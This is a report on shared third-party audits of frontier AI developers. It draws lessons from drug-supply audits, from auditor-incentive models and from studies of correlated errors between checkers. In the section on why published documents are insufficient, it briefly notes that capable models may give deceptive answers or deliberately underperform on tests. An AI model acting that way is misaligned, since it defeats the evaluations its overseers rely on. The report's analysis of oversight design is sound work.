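# Shared third-party audits of frontier AI developers: lessons from drug supply chains and from research on auditors

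## Audits, who pays for them and who relies on them

An audit is an examination of an organisation, or of something it makes or runs, against criteria set beforehand. Buyers, regulators, insurers and investors use audits to decide how far to trust an organisation they cannot examine themselves. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the organisation nor its customer. In a shared audit, several parties rely on one report instead of their own audits. Drug makers and drug regulators often accept one audit or inspection of a factory instead of many. Several groups are now calling for outside examination of the developers of the most capable AI models, and sharing might make that examination cheaper, more rigorous, or both.

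Suppose a factory makes one drug ingredient and sells it to ten drug makers, and an AI company trains one model and sells access to thousands of firms, which build it into their own products. The factory and the AI company are the auditees, the organisations under audit. The drug makers and the firms are relying parties, and so is any regulator or insurer that acts on an audit report it did not produce.

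### Who examines whom

Most of the formal terms come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary published jointly by two international standards bodies. In a first-party audit, the factory checks its own production lines. In a second-party audit, a drug maker sends its quality staff to the factory. A third-party auditor is independent of the factory and has no interest in the ingredient as a user. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the type of audit depends on who controls it, regardless of who employs the auditor. A consultant whom the factory hires and directs therefore still performs a first-party audit, and an outside firm directed by a drug maker performs a second-party one.

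Drug regulators and many writers on AI use "third party" more loosely, and apply it to that outside firm. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, describes third-party auditors as only "ostensibly independent". Sources also differ on how to classify regulators' audits. ISO/IEC's glossary counts regulators among those who represent users, which makes their audits second-party, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The wide sense of "third party" (anyone who is neither the auditee nor its customer) is workable, provided one also asks who chose the auditor and who pays. *Outsider Oversight* likewise advises looking at each scheme's arrangements rather than its label.

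Four kinds of activity are easy to confuse:

- An audit gathers information and evaluates objectively how far the auditee meets requirements that were fixed in advance.
- An inspection, in the glossary's sense, examines a thing and may rest on professional judgement against quite general requirements. In medicines the word has a narrower, legal meaning. Under the EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the main European law on medicines for people, officials of the regulator carry out inspections, with powers to enter factories and take samples. A customer's auditor has only the rights that the factory grants by contract.
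- Certification is a third party's formal statement that the auditee has met the requirements. ISO/IEC's glossary adds that such a statement does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.
- Accreditation is a judgement on the auditor. A supervising body attests that the auditor is competent and impartial and works consistently.

The ingredient factory can choose among accredited certifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The paper, a proposal by several dozen researchers, is the fullest account so far of what auditing these companies would involve.

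### Good manufacturing practice and the drug maker's duty

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legal quality rules for making medicines. The rules exist because nobody can establish the quality of a medicine by testing the finished product alone. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of two million. If 2,000 tablets in the batch were bad, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about nine times in ten. GMP therefore covers the manufacturing process, and a GMP audit examines the state of the buildings, the calibration of equipment, the training of staff and the procedures at each step.

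A drug maker must also establish that a supplier is fit before using its material (supplier qualification). EU law is strict about active substances, the ingredients that give a medicine its effect. A drug maker may use only active substances made under GMP, and it must verify this by auditing the manufacturer's and distributors' sites. It may do the audits itself or contract them out "without prejudice to his responsibility", which means it remains responsible either way. Each of the ten drug makers therefore has its own duty to check the same building.

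The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes its inspectors' interpretation of these rules. Under its *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, a drug maker can accept a contracted third party's audit instead of doing its own if the drug maker has evaluated the contractor and the authorities can see the report on request. Several drug makers can also hire one auditor jointly, but they must sign the contract before the audit, and the scope must fit the ingredients they have in common. This is a pooled audit, which a group of customers commissions and steers together. EMA's *Questions and answers on how should third party audit(s) be reflected* (2025) applies the same principles to drug makers that share audit reports on one supplier.

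A drug maker remains responsible when it relies on an outside audit of a supplier. This is true even if a regulator has inspected the supplier's factory, and the drug maker may use the result of that inspection only as one input when it decides which suppliers to audit first. Regulators can save each other work through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept one another's inspections, but this doesn't remove the drug maker's duty either. Each drug maker relies on a "qualified person", a named specialist who certifies batches for release. That person must evaluate the outside auditor's report, including any conflicts of interest, and must not release the medicine without knowing that the auditors gave a positive recommendation.

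A drug maker that relies on a shared audit needs the full report. EMA expects the report to record the days spent on site, the products and buildings examined, any area where the factory refused access, and each deficiency with its seriousness. It should also state what the factory must do, and what evidence it must provide, to close a finding. British guidance on veterinary medicines, *VMR Manufacturing Q&A*, allows a manufacturer to rely on someone else's audit but does not accept a bare statement that the supplier passed. Rules like these remove part of the saving from sharing an audit, since ten drug makers that share one must each evaluate it, but they also mean that ten readers with something at stake examine the report.

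### Who pays the auditor

The money can come from the auditee, from the relying parties or from a common fund. Each source creates its own conflict of interest.

In the auditee-pays model, the factory chooses and pays its auditor. This is convenient because the factory controls access to its site and one fee can produce a report for all ten customers. But the auditor wants to be hired again next year, and a harsh report puts that at risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping", which in their view happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Some contracts strengthen the incentive to be lenient by paying the auditor only if the factory passes, and EMA lists such payments among the conflicts that auditors must declare.

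If the drug makers pay, the auditor doesn't depend on the factory for its fee. But a drug maker with no other source for the ingredient loses production if the factory fails the audit, so it may not want bad news. EMA also sees a potential conflict of interest when an auditor can profit from selling a report, particularly to several drug makers with the same supplier, probably because a report that clears the factory would find more buyers than one that condemns it. Insurers rely on audits too, and Brundage and colleagues consider them natural payers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. That reasoning applies only to harms the policy covers, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether.

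A common fund for audits could draw on an industry-wide levy or a pool run by a regulator, and the fund's managers would assign the auditors. The auditor would then have little reason to please the auditee, but it may have reason to please the managers. An industry body answers to its members, and a government agency that has already bought or approved a product may prefer that the audit find no serious problems. An auditor with guaranteed assignments may also work less hard.

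The company that pays for an audit does not have to choose the auditor. A factory can pay for an auditor picked by a regulator, which gives the auditor much less reason to be lenient and does not require anyone else to fund the audit. Raji and colleagues list selection, compensation and compulsory rotation as separate parts of an auditor's independence.

Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Even an assessor that takes no fee needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because evidence about the alternatives is still limited.

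### Who wants assurance about frontier developers

Governments want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and whether the developer can protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them could run a copy of the model. Business customers want to know whether the model is reliable and whether their data stay private. Insurers need information to set a price for coverage. Many of the possible harms would fall on the public, who have no contract with anyone involved.

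Demand for audits is growing on all these sides. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, covers recent state laws, federal bills, executive action and industry proposals. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would create a market of independent verifiers, a single testing body, or a government office that approves systems before release.

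Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why reading what developers publish is not enough for these parties. Public documents rarely state the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some secrecy is also justified, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people break it. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where tests of the public product cannot reach them. More capable models may also give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on a test. As with the tablets, testing samples of a model's output leaves much unknown about how the company built the model and how it guards it.

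A bank, a ministry and an insurer may all need to know whether the same developer secures its model weights, has safeguards that work and follows its own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses and agencies could rely on a shared assessment instead of each attempting its own, which would most help those with little in-house expertise. They add that an audit of a firm that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

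Still, the overlap is partial. A hospital also has to know how the model performs on its own wards, which an audit of the developer will not establish. People who are affected by a system without buying it may have concerns that no customer raises. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers attend much more to the police who use it than to the neighbourhoods where they use it. Brundage and colleagues say a single standard audit would be too weak for some purposes and too burdensome for others, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to mark how much confidence an audit supports. Audits of AI developers can also go out of date faster than audits of factories, because developers change their systems constantly. A sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and thousands of firms might go on relying on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology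 warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Cost, and the chance that someone finds and reports a serious defect

Sharing makes audits cheaper only if it lowers the combined spending of the relying parties and the auditee. The relying parties spend money on fees, travel and evaluating reports, while the auditee spends it on hosting auditors, producing documents and answering findings. An arrangement that only moves the bill from the drug makers to the factory does not lower the total.

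Rigour is harder to pin down. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, observe that even in financial auditing, with its long history, there is little agreement on what audit quality means. One of the two most cited definitions, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, is DeAngelo's from 1981: the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. The idea carries over to factories and AI companies if "serious defect" replaces "breach":

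chance that a defect is found and reported = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found

Finding a defect depends mostly on an auditor's skill, time and access, while reporting it depends mostly on incentives. In a hypothetical example, an expert auditor who finds 80% of serious defects but reports only half of those would report 40% of the total. A less able auditor who finds 50% and reports 90% of those would report 45%. Better access would help the expert find more defects, but the expert would still report only half of them. When several parties share an audit, the finding also has to reach all of them, and a summary that leaves out the awkward parts may omit it.

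Nobody observes this probability directly, because a defect that every auditor missed leaves no entry in the records. A long list of findings may mean a careful auditor or a bad factory. Researchers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. Theory can establish the conditions under which sharing audits saves money or weakens the incentive to look hard, but not how often those conditions hold. Sharing programmes, such as Rx-360 among drug companies, record how many audits they shared and sometimes the price, but seldom what the auditors missed. Experiments that change who chooses and pays the auditor can come closer to measuring the probability, because researchers can send a second team to measure the same site again. Statistical studies cover far more audits, but auditors and auditees are rarely matched at random. Reports of failures describe how a danger got past people who trusted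 a clean audit report, but they give no failure rate because investigators start from a known disaster.

The direct evidence on AI audits is more recent. Accounts of outside assessments show what developers have so far let assessors see, and experiments on access measure how much more an auditor finds with access to a model's internals than with its outputs alone. Laws and pledges determine who will demand a report and what it must cover, and one audit can serve two of them only where their requirements are the same.

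## Theory: what sharing an audit saves and what it can lose

### When a shared report is cheaper

Ten drug makers that each audit the same factory pay ten times for much of the same work. Let F be the fixed cost of one audit, which covers gaining access, learning the site and the time of the factory's own staff. Let v be the cost of the questions that matter to only one buyer, such as how the factory handles that buyer's grade of the ingredient. Let r be the cost to one buyer of reading and evaluating a shared report. For n relying parties:

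- separate audits cost n(F + v)
- a shared audit costs F + nv + nr
- sharing therefore saves (n − 1)F − nr

The saving does not depend on v, because somebody has to answer each buyer's own questions under either arrangement. Suppose F is 10 working days, v is 2 days and r is 1 day. Ten buyers then spend 120 days on separate audits or 40 on a shared one. Two buyers spend 24 days on separate audits or 16 on a shared one.

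Sharing takes more time than separate audits once r exceeds F(n − 1)/n, which is half of F for two buyers and nine-tenths of F for ten. EMA requires each drug maker to evaluate the full report, which raises r. If that evaluation took six days, two buyers would spend slightly less time on separate audits, while ten would still save 30 days by sharing. A larger v doesn't change the number of days saved, but it makes them a smaller share of the total. Ten hospitals that each need 40 days of work on how an AI model performs on their own wards would spend 500 days on separate audits, and sharing would save 80 of them, or 16%.

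The formula also assumes that every party would otherwise pay for its own audit. If only three of the ten buyers would have done so, their separate audits take 36 days, and a shared audit that serves all ten takes 40. The total rises, but seven more buyers get a report. Most of the thousands of firms that build on a frontier model are probably in the position of those seven, so the main benefit of sharing for them is assurance they would otherwise lack, rather than savings.

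### Ten short audits against one long one

The cost model leaves out how many defects the auditors find. Suppose that each of ten buyers sends its own auditor for five days, for a total of 50 days, and that each auditor has a 30% chance of catching a serious defect. If the buyers keep their findings private, each has a 30% chance of learning about the defect. They may be better protected than that, since a buyer that finds the defect may make the factory repair it, which helps the other nine too. If the buyers share their findings, they all learn about the defect unless all ten auditors miss it. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so each buyer has about a 97% chance of learning about the defect from the same 50 days of work.

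A single shared audit of 15 days might have a 70% chance of catching the defect. Three five-day audits with exchanged findings would have a 66% chance, slightly lower because each auditor has to learn the site separately. Two 15-day audits by different firms would have a 91% chance but take 30 days of work.

These figures assume that every auditor could find every defect. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that no auditor's method can detect the defect, perhaps because they all follow one checklist that omits it. To keep the single-audit chances at 30% for a short audit and 70% for a long one, the auditors must catch 37.5% and 87.5% of detectable defects. The chance of finding the defect is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625¹⁰), or about 79.3%, with ten short audits and 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²), or about 78.8%, with two long ones.

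| Arrangement | Days of audit work | Chance of detection if misses are independent | Chance if 20% of defects are outside every auditor's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short audits, findings private | 50 | 30% for each buyer | 30% for each buyer |
| Ten short audits, findings exchanged | 50 | 97% | 79% |
| One long shared audit | 15 | 70% | 70% |
| Two long shared audits by different firms | 30 | 91% | 79% |

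In this example, one long shared audit takes fewer days than ten private audits and is more rigorous. If the findings of the ten audits already circulate, switching to the shared audit saves 35 days but lowers the chance of detection, by 27 percentage points if misses are independent and by 9 if auditors share a blind spot. With the blind spot, the ten short audits take 20 days more than the two long ones and raise the chance of detection by about half a percentage point. No number of further audits by the same methods could raise it above 80%.

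### When auditors miss the same things

How much a second audit is worth therefore depends on whether the two auditors tend to miss the same defects. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two AI models that check the same claims, and the arithmetic holds for any two checkers. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each one misses a defect, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

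chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two long audits each miss 30% of defects. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 9% of defects. In the blind-spot example, both miss the same 21%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between their misses.

Buyers can also use the formula to work out how much thoroughness they can give up for a second auditor that makes different mistakes. Suppose they replace the second long audit with a five-day audit by a firm whose misses are independent of the first firm's. The new firm catches only 30% of defects, but together the two firms miss 0.3 × 0.7, which is again 21%, in 20 days instead of 30. A weaker auditor can therefore be as useful as a strong one that uses the usual method, provided the weaker auditor's method is truly different. Such an auditor is hard to find, because people who work separately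 still tend to make the same mistakes.

Software engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on the output. This assumed that the programs would fail independently. In the classic test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. They ran every program on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected at those individual failure rates if failures were independent.

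About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the programs that shared faults came from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. One possible reason for the shared faults is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Another is that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. Both could apply to auditors trained on the same standard, although auditors, unlike programs, can question staff and follow up an odd answer.

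AI models that check other AI models have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models in pairs, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem. Two audit firms that rely on similar AI models to test a frontier system could therefore be less independent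 than they appear.

### Why an auditor might keep quiet

The detection figures so far assume that an auditor reports whatever it finds, but a shared audit makes all the relying parties depend on one auditor's honesty. Suppose each auditor reports only 60% of the serious defects it finds, and decides what to report independently of the others. If their misses are also independent, the chance that a serious defect is reported falls from 70% to 42% for a single long audit, from 91% to 66% for two long audits, and only from 97% to 86% for ten short audits with exchanged findings. Ten audits lose less because a defect that one auditor hides may still appear in another's report. That protection shrinks if the factory hires all ten auditors, since they then have the same reason to stay silent.

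A purely self-interested auditor gains by silence when

future profit lost by reporting > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

An auditor might expect to earn another $300,000 from a client that would leave after a harsh report. If there is a 5% chance that anyone will trace a hidden defect back to the audit, reporting the defect is more profitable than hiding it only when exposure would cost the auditor more than $6 million.

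The best-known argument about the two sides of this comparison is in DeAngelo (1981), *Auditor size and audit quality*. As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, an auditor spends extra effort in the first year learning about a new client. Auditors compete for the contract, so the winner charges less than that first year costs and recovers the difference from later fees. The client then has leverage because it can threaten to take those later profits away. But if the auditor hides a problem for one client and the truth comes out, it may lose its other clients too. The future profits the auditor expects from those other clients act as a "collateral bond" for honest behaviour, and a large auditor has more to lose.

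A simple model shows how strong the effect of size could be. An auditor has k equally profitable clients. If it reports a defect, it loses that client and keeps the other k − 1. If it hides the defect, it keeps all k clients unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses them all. Honesty is then more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is above 1/k. This threshold is 1% for an auditor with 100 clients and 20% for one with five. Few companies train frontier models, so a firm that specialises in auditing them will be closer to the five-client case. A large firm with many other clients has more to lose, provided those clients would leave over a failure in its AI work.

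The argument has gaps. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a problem very vague. The bond gives an auditor a reason to report problems but does much less to help find them. The argument also depends on whether the profits that matter are the firm's or the local office's. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, point out that local offices of the big accounting firms sign the contracts and issue the reports. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales that the whole firm audited, but an average client made up about 8% of its local office's total, so an office could depend on a client even if the firm did not.

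Reynolds and Francis nevertheless found that the offices treated larger clients more strictly. They attribute this to the risk of lawsuits and to the greater damage that a failed audit of a large client would do to the auditor's reputation. A claim for a 10% fall in the market value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any of these audit firms. An auditor whose contracts with AI developers exclude liability would not face that threat.

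Sharing an audit can make the auditor more or less strict. When more parties rely on a report, a hidden defect could harm more people, and more people might trace it, so the auditor's expected penalty rises. But if the auditee pays, an auditor whose one contract replaces ten also has more income to lose by reporting harshly. Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund, as researchers did in an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, makes their future income depend less on whether their reports please the auditee.

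### Shopping for a clean report

An auditee that chooses its auditors can also hire several and show only the most favourable report. Suppose a factory with a serious defect hires three auditors, each of whom has an independent 70% chance of catching it and reports honestly. If the relying parties see all three reports, they learn of the defect 97% of the time. If the factory controls which reports they see, it has at least one clean report to show them 66% of the time.

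*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this for agencies that rate bonds and other investments. A rating agency privately receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and offers the seller a rating. The seller pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives and discount the rating, while others take it at face value. A seller never pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency rates a bad investment as good whenever its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation, which is the chance that the investment defaults multiplied by the future profits the agency would then lose. Inflated ratings are therefore more likely in booms, when defaults are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value.

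In much of the model, competition between agencies makes things worse. Two honest agencies produce a less efficient market than one, because the seller has more chances to get a good rating to show trusting investors. Two honest agencies are still better than a single dishonest one. Competition does this harm only if enough investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues suggest that many might be, because fund managers have little reason to question a rating if their pay barely depends on the outcome or if their rules simply require a good rating. A company that needs an audit report only to satisfy a legal requirement would also have little reason to question it.

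In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, a model of the same market, outsiders cannot see which agencies the seller approached, so even a sceptical reader who receives a single clean report cannot tell whether it was the seller's first attempt or fourth.

Bolton and colleagues examine several remedies:

- The seller pays before the agency does its analysis, whatever the result. This removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, but the seller can still bury a bad one.
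- The agency must publish every rating that a seller has paid for. Combined with payment in advance, this removes both problems in the model.
- The seller must buy ratings from both agencies. Neither agency's fee then depends on what it says, and investors get all the information.

An agency paid in advance earns the same fee even if its work is careless, so it has little reason to be careful. Bolton and colleagues therefore add that somebody should oversee the agencies' methods. They also doubt that rules can stop a seller from learning its likely rating in informal conversations before it hires an agency. The equivalent for audits would be a fixed fee, a register that records each engagement before the work starts, and a contract that sends the report directly to every relying party.

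### Who commissions the audit

If the relying parties commission the audit themselves, the auditee can't choose an auditor that will favor it. But each party would rather let another commission the audit. Suppose an audit costs the equivalent of 15 days' work and its report is worth 6 days to each of ten buyers. The report is worth 60 days to the group, but no single buyer will pay the equivalent of 15 days for a benefit worth 6.

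Free-riding can block the audit even when a buyer would gain from commissioning it alone. Suppose the report is worth 20 days to each buyer, and each decides without talking to the others. A buyer that commissions the audit gains a net 5 days, and a buyer that waits gains 20 if anyone else commissions it. In the equilibrium where all the buyers behave alike, each is indifferent between the two choices, which requires a 75% chance that all the others wait. With two buyers, nobody commissions the audit 56% of the time. With ten, nobody does so 73% of the time, although the report would be worth 200 days to them in total. Real buyers can talk to each other, so these figures apply only when nobody organises them.

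Buyers that do audit may also put in less effort when they expect to see one another's results. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) compares three arrangements for two buyers with one supplier. In the first, each buyer audits separately and acts alone. In the second, they still audit separately but exchange reports, and both reject the supplier if it fails either audit. In the third, they run one joint audit, split its cost equally, and both reject the supplier if it fails. The buyers choose how thoroughly to audit, and the supplier chooses how much to spend on complying with the rules.

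With the prices and penalties that Caro and colleagues use in their charts, and a fairly low cost of auditing, their equations give the following results:

| Arrangement | Chance that one audit catches a violation | Chance that the supplier complies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate audits | 23% | 54% |
| Separate audits, reports exchanged | 15% | 65% |
| One joint audit, cost split | 30% | 70% |

When buyers exchange reports, each one audits less. The supplier still complies more, because two weaker audits together catch more than one buyer's audit did before, and a supplier that fails either one loses both customers. The joint audit does best because each buyer pays only half the cost of extra thoroughness. But it leaves the supplier with the lowest profit of the three arrangements, so suppliers have reason to resist a joint audit unless the buyers compensate them.

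Exchanging reports can lower compliance when audits are very cheap and compliance is expensive for the supplier, because each buyer leaves the work to the other. In one such case, the chance that a single audit catches a violation falls from 68% to 43%, and compliance falls from 86% to 85%. The harm is small here, but the model has only two buyers, and the temptation to leave the work to others should grow with their number.

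A tougher collective penalty does not remove the temptation to audit less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models one AI system auditing another, draws on a result known as the "paradox of penalties". In the simplest inspection games, a larger penalty for violations leads the inspector to check less often, and the rate of compliance stays the same because it depends only on the inspector's own costs and benefits. In Caro and colleagues' model, where the supplier can adjust its effort gradually, a larger penalty does increase compliance, but the buyers still audit less. Ten customers that jointly threaten to leave an AI developer may therefore each feel less need to check on it.

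The usual remedy for free-riding is to agree on how to split the cost before the audit begins. If ten buyers share a 15-day audit equally, each covers the cost of 1.5 days, and all of them gain. EMA requires drug makers to sign a joint contract before the audit, which also settles who pays.

A licence fee can recover some of the cost of an audit afterwards. Suppose one buyer commissions the audit and charges each of the others the cost of 1.5 audit days for the report. If all nine others buy it, the first buyer ends up paying the same as they do. The first buyer bears the risk that some won't, so an early participant needs a discount or a share of later sales. If the auditor sells the licences, the conflict of interest that EMA describes arises again.

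Under a credit system, which Rx-360 uses, a company that sponsors an audit earns access to other audit reports. Credits work best when companies have many suppliers in common, so that each can sponsor some audits and rely on reports from the others. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than drug suppliers, so there would be fewer reports to trade, and agreeing on how to split the cost is probably simpler.

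These payments get the audit done, but they don't ensure that anyone reads it. Each of ten buyers can reduce its reading cost r by assuming that the other nine have studied the report. If all ten do this, they could all miss a weak audit. The EMA makes this harder by requiring each drug maker's qualified person to evaluate the report.

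## Programme records: companies that share audits of their suppliers

Rx-360 is a non-profit consortium of drug makers and their suppliers. It formed in 2009, a year after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, killed dozens of patients. In its Joint Audit Program, a few drug makers split the cost of one audit of a supplier, and other companies can later pay to read the report.

### Three models and an antitrust question

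*Rx-360 Audit Programs*, a letter from the consortium's lawyers to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the problem the founders saw (Lewers and Blenkinsop, 2010). A drug maker may buy from hundreds or thousands of sites and usually audits each one only once every several years. Popular suppliers host many near-identical audits, while a supplier that sells small quantities to each customer may host hardly any.

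More than 125 people from drug companies, suppliers and the FDA came to the Rx-360 consortium's launch meeting in June 2009. They voted on three ways to share audits (Sethi, 2009, *Three Shared Audit Models Tested at Rx-360 Consortium's Launch Meeting*).

| Model | Who starts the audit | How other members get the report | Share who thought it viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | One company, using an approved audit firm or its own staff | They pay 10% of what the audit cost | 67% |
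| Led by Rx-360 | Several companies, unnamed to one another | They buy it from Rx-360 | 90% |
| Subscription | Nobody; members deposit reports they already have, with secrets blacked out | They pay a nominal fee | 81% |

People may consider a model viable without planning to use it. When the organisers asked how comfortable people were with sharing audits at all, 18% were ready to start, 33% thought they could adapt fairly easily, 33% saw a need for significant rework and 16% ruled it out. Some attendees doubted that one scope could suit companies of different types and sizes. Others wanted some form of FDA endorsement, and very detailed standards before they would trust an outside auditor's results.

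The consortium also needed to know whether the scheme was legal, because competitors who jointly judge a supplier could end up boycotting it or learning what each other buys. In September 2010 the FTC's staff replied that they had no present intention to recommend a challenge. They reasoned that the programmes did not require members to exchange competitively significant information, limited members' ability to use the programmes against competition, protected audited firms from coordinated misuse, and were likely to improve efficiency and quality. The staff's opinion did not bind the Commission or the courts.

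That clearance depended partly on the buyers acting independently. Rx-360 neither approves nor disqualifies a supplier, and each sponsor decides alone what to do about the findings. In the model by Caro and colleagues, shared audits improved compliance partly because both buyers agreed to drop a supplier that failed. Rx-360's members make no such agreement, so a supplier with a bad report may lose one customer and keep the rest. An AI developer's customers would probably need legal advice before jointly threatening to leave.

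### From request to report

Under Rx-360's *Audit Sponsoring Guide* (2026), a company that wants a site audited first sends a request. If Rx-360 has audited the site recently, it offers the existing report. Otherwise the company signs a form that makes it a sponsor, and Rx-360 looks for other sponsors, typically up to a total of three. A company may also sponsor an audit alone.

With the illustrative figures used earlier, three sponsors sharing an audit would save 17 of 36 days, while ten buyers would save 80 of 120. Most of the possible saving therefore has to come from companies that buy the report later.

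The sponsors do not learn one another's names. In the design that Lewers and Blenkinsop described, Rx-360's secretariat and the supplier both knew who had asked for the audit, but the supplier had to keep the names secret. The supplier could refuse the audit or exclude any sponsor without giving a reason. The lawyers expected it to exclude mainly companies it saw as competitors. Rx-360 still matches sponsors confidentially and carries all messages between them, so sponsors with the same concern about a factory cannot discuss it directly.

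Rx-360 assigns an outside auditor based on the site, the expertise needed and which auditors are available. *Value of Rx-360* (Smith, 2023), by a GSK manager on Rx-360's board, lists five contracted firms, including SQA Services and Qualifyze. Under the original design, a committee of members chose the firms on cost, experience and other objective criteria, and the consortium excluded auditors from membership to avoid conflicts of interest. The sponsors pay for the audit, and the supplier pays no fee to host it, according to Rx-360's *Joint Audit Program Overview* (2025). This removes the strongest reason for leniency that auditors have when the audited company pays them, although Rx-360 lets some suppliers sponsor audits of their own sites.

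Members write the checklists in working groups that include suppliers. The consortium started from existing public standards. Its standard for active ingredients uses ICH Q7, the international GMP guide for those ingredients, and adds material on the diseases related to mad cow disease. The consortium published that standard a month after the FTC's opinion, according to CPhI Online's *Rx-360 publishes audit standards*. Separate checklists cover basic chemicals and supply chain security. A common checklist makes reports easier to compare, but it also raises the risk that every audit will miss the same problem.

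Sponsors can add their own questions. According to a case study by Rx-360 (2022), GSK did this to examine a particular quality system or follow up an earlier corrective action. GSK received the answers in a separate report, and the general report omitted them for confidentiality. Other companies that rely on the same audit may therefore never learn of a problem that appears only in the answer to one sponsor's question.

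Agreeing on scope also takes work. In an anonymous supplier's account published by Rx-360 (2024), one co-sponsor tried to widen the audit a week before it began, and at another site the parties went back and forth over the report until it had the details particular customers wanted. Rx-360 warns that it can rarely speed up an audit because it has to protect confidentiality and keep everyone in agreement.

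### How the supplier clears the report

In *The Life of an Rx-360 Auditor*, Hedrick describes a process in which the supplier helps set the audit's scope, length and agenda. Within three days of the closing meeting, Rx-360 sends out a form with the preliminary observations. The supplier then has seven calendar days to comment on the draft report. The auditor deals with the comments, and Rx-360's quality team reviews the draft before the sponsors see it.

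In the 2010 design, the draft report went to the sponsors first. The auditor had to tell them immediately about any "critical" observation, meaning one that pointed to a failure likely to harm patients or spoil a product. If the supplier contested a finding, a majority of the sponsors decided how the final report would classify it, but each sponsor could classify it differently for its own purposes.

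Letting a supplier review the draft can make an audit report more accurate. One site in the anonymous account caught "a few mistakes and inaccuracies" this way. But the supplier can also use the review to persuade the auditor to drop an unfavourable finding before any customer learns of it. Rx-360 could compare first drafts with final reports to see which happens more often.

The final report sorts observations into "Potentially Critical" and "Other", so a badly calibrated instrument and a missing signature could both come under "Other". Rx-360 explains that customers rank problems in their own ways, so it leaves finer grading to them. This is fair to customers with different procedures, but each must spend more time evaluating the report.

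The supplier must then say how it will correct each problem. Originally, the auditor and a majority of the sponsors had to agree to the plan. One lead sponsor checked the repair of critical problems, and the supplier reported its own progress on the rest. Rx-360's staff can now track the corrections until they are complete. Rx-360's list of common questions describes this tracking as a required part of every audit, but its 2026 guide describes it as optional for sponsors. Either way, sponsors get the report without waiting for the repairs, so readers have to check which findings are still open.

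### Licences and credits

Companies that did not sponsor an audit can license the report for a list price of $5,000, or half that for members. CPhI Online's undated notice, *Rx-360 Makes Available Additional Supplier Audit Reports for Purchase*, gives the same prices. Before paying, a company can see a redacted cover page with the site, date, scope and materials covered. After paying, it receives the full report, the auditor's qualifications, the agenda, a closing letter and any documents on corrective action.

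The supplier must approve each company's licence to read a report. This protects trade secrets, but it also lets a supplier with a poor report refuse new readers. The sponsors will already have the report, so the supplier cannot hide it completely, unlike the seller in Bolton and colleagues' model, who can hide a bad rating. Still, the reports that circulate most widely are probably better than average.

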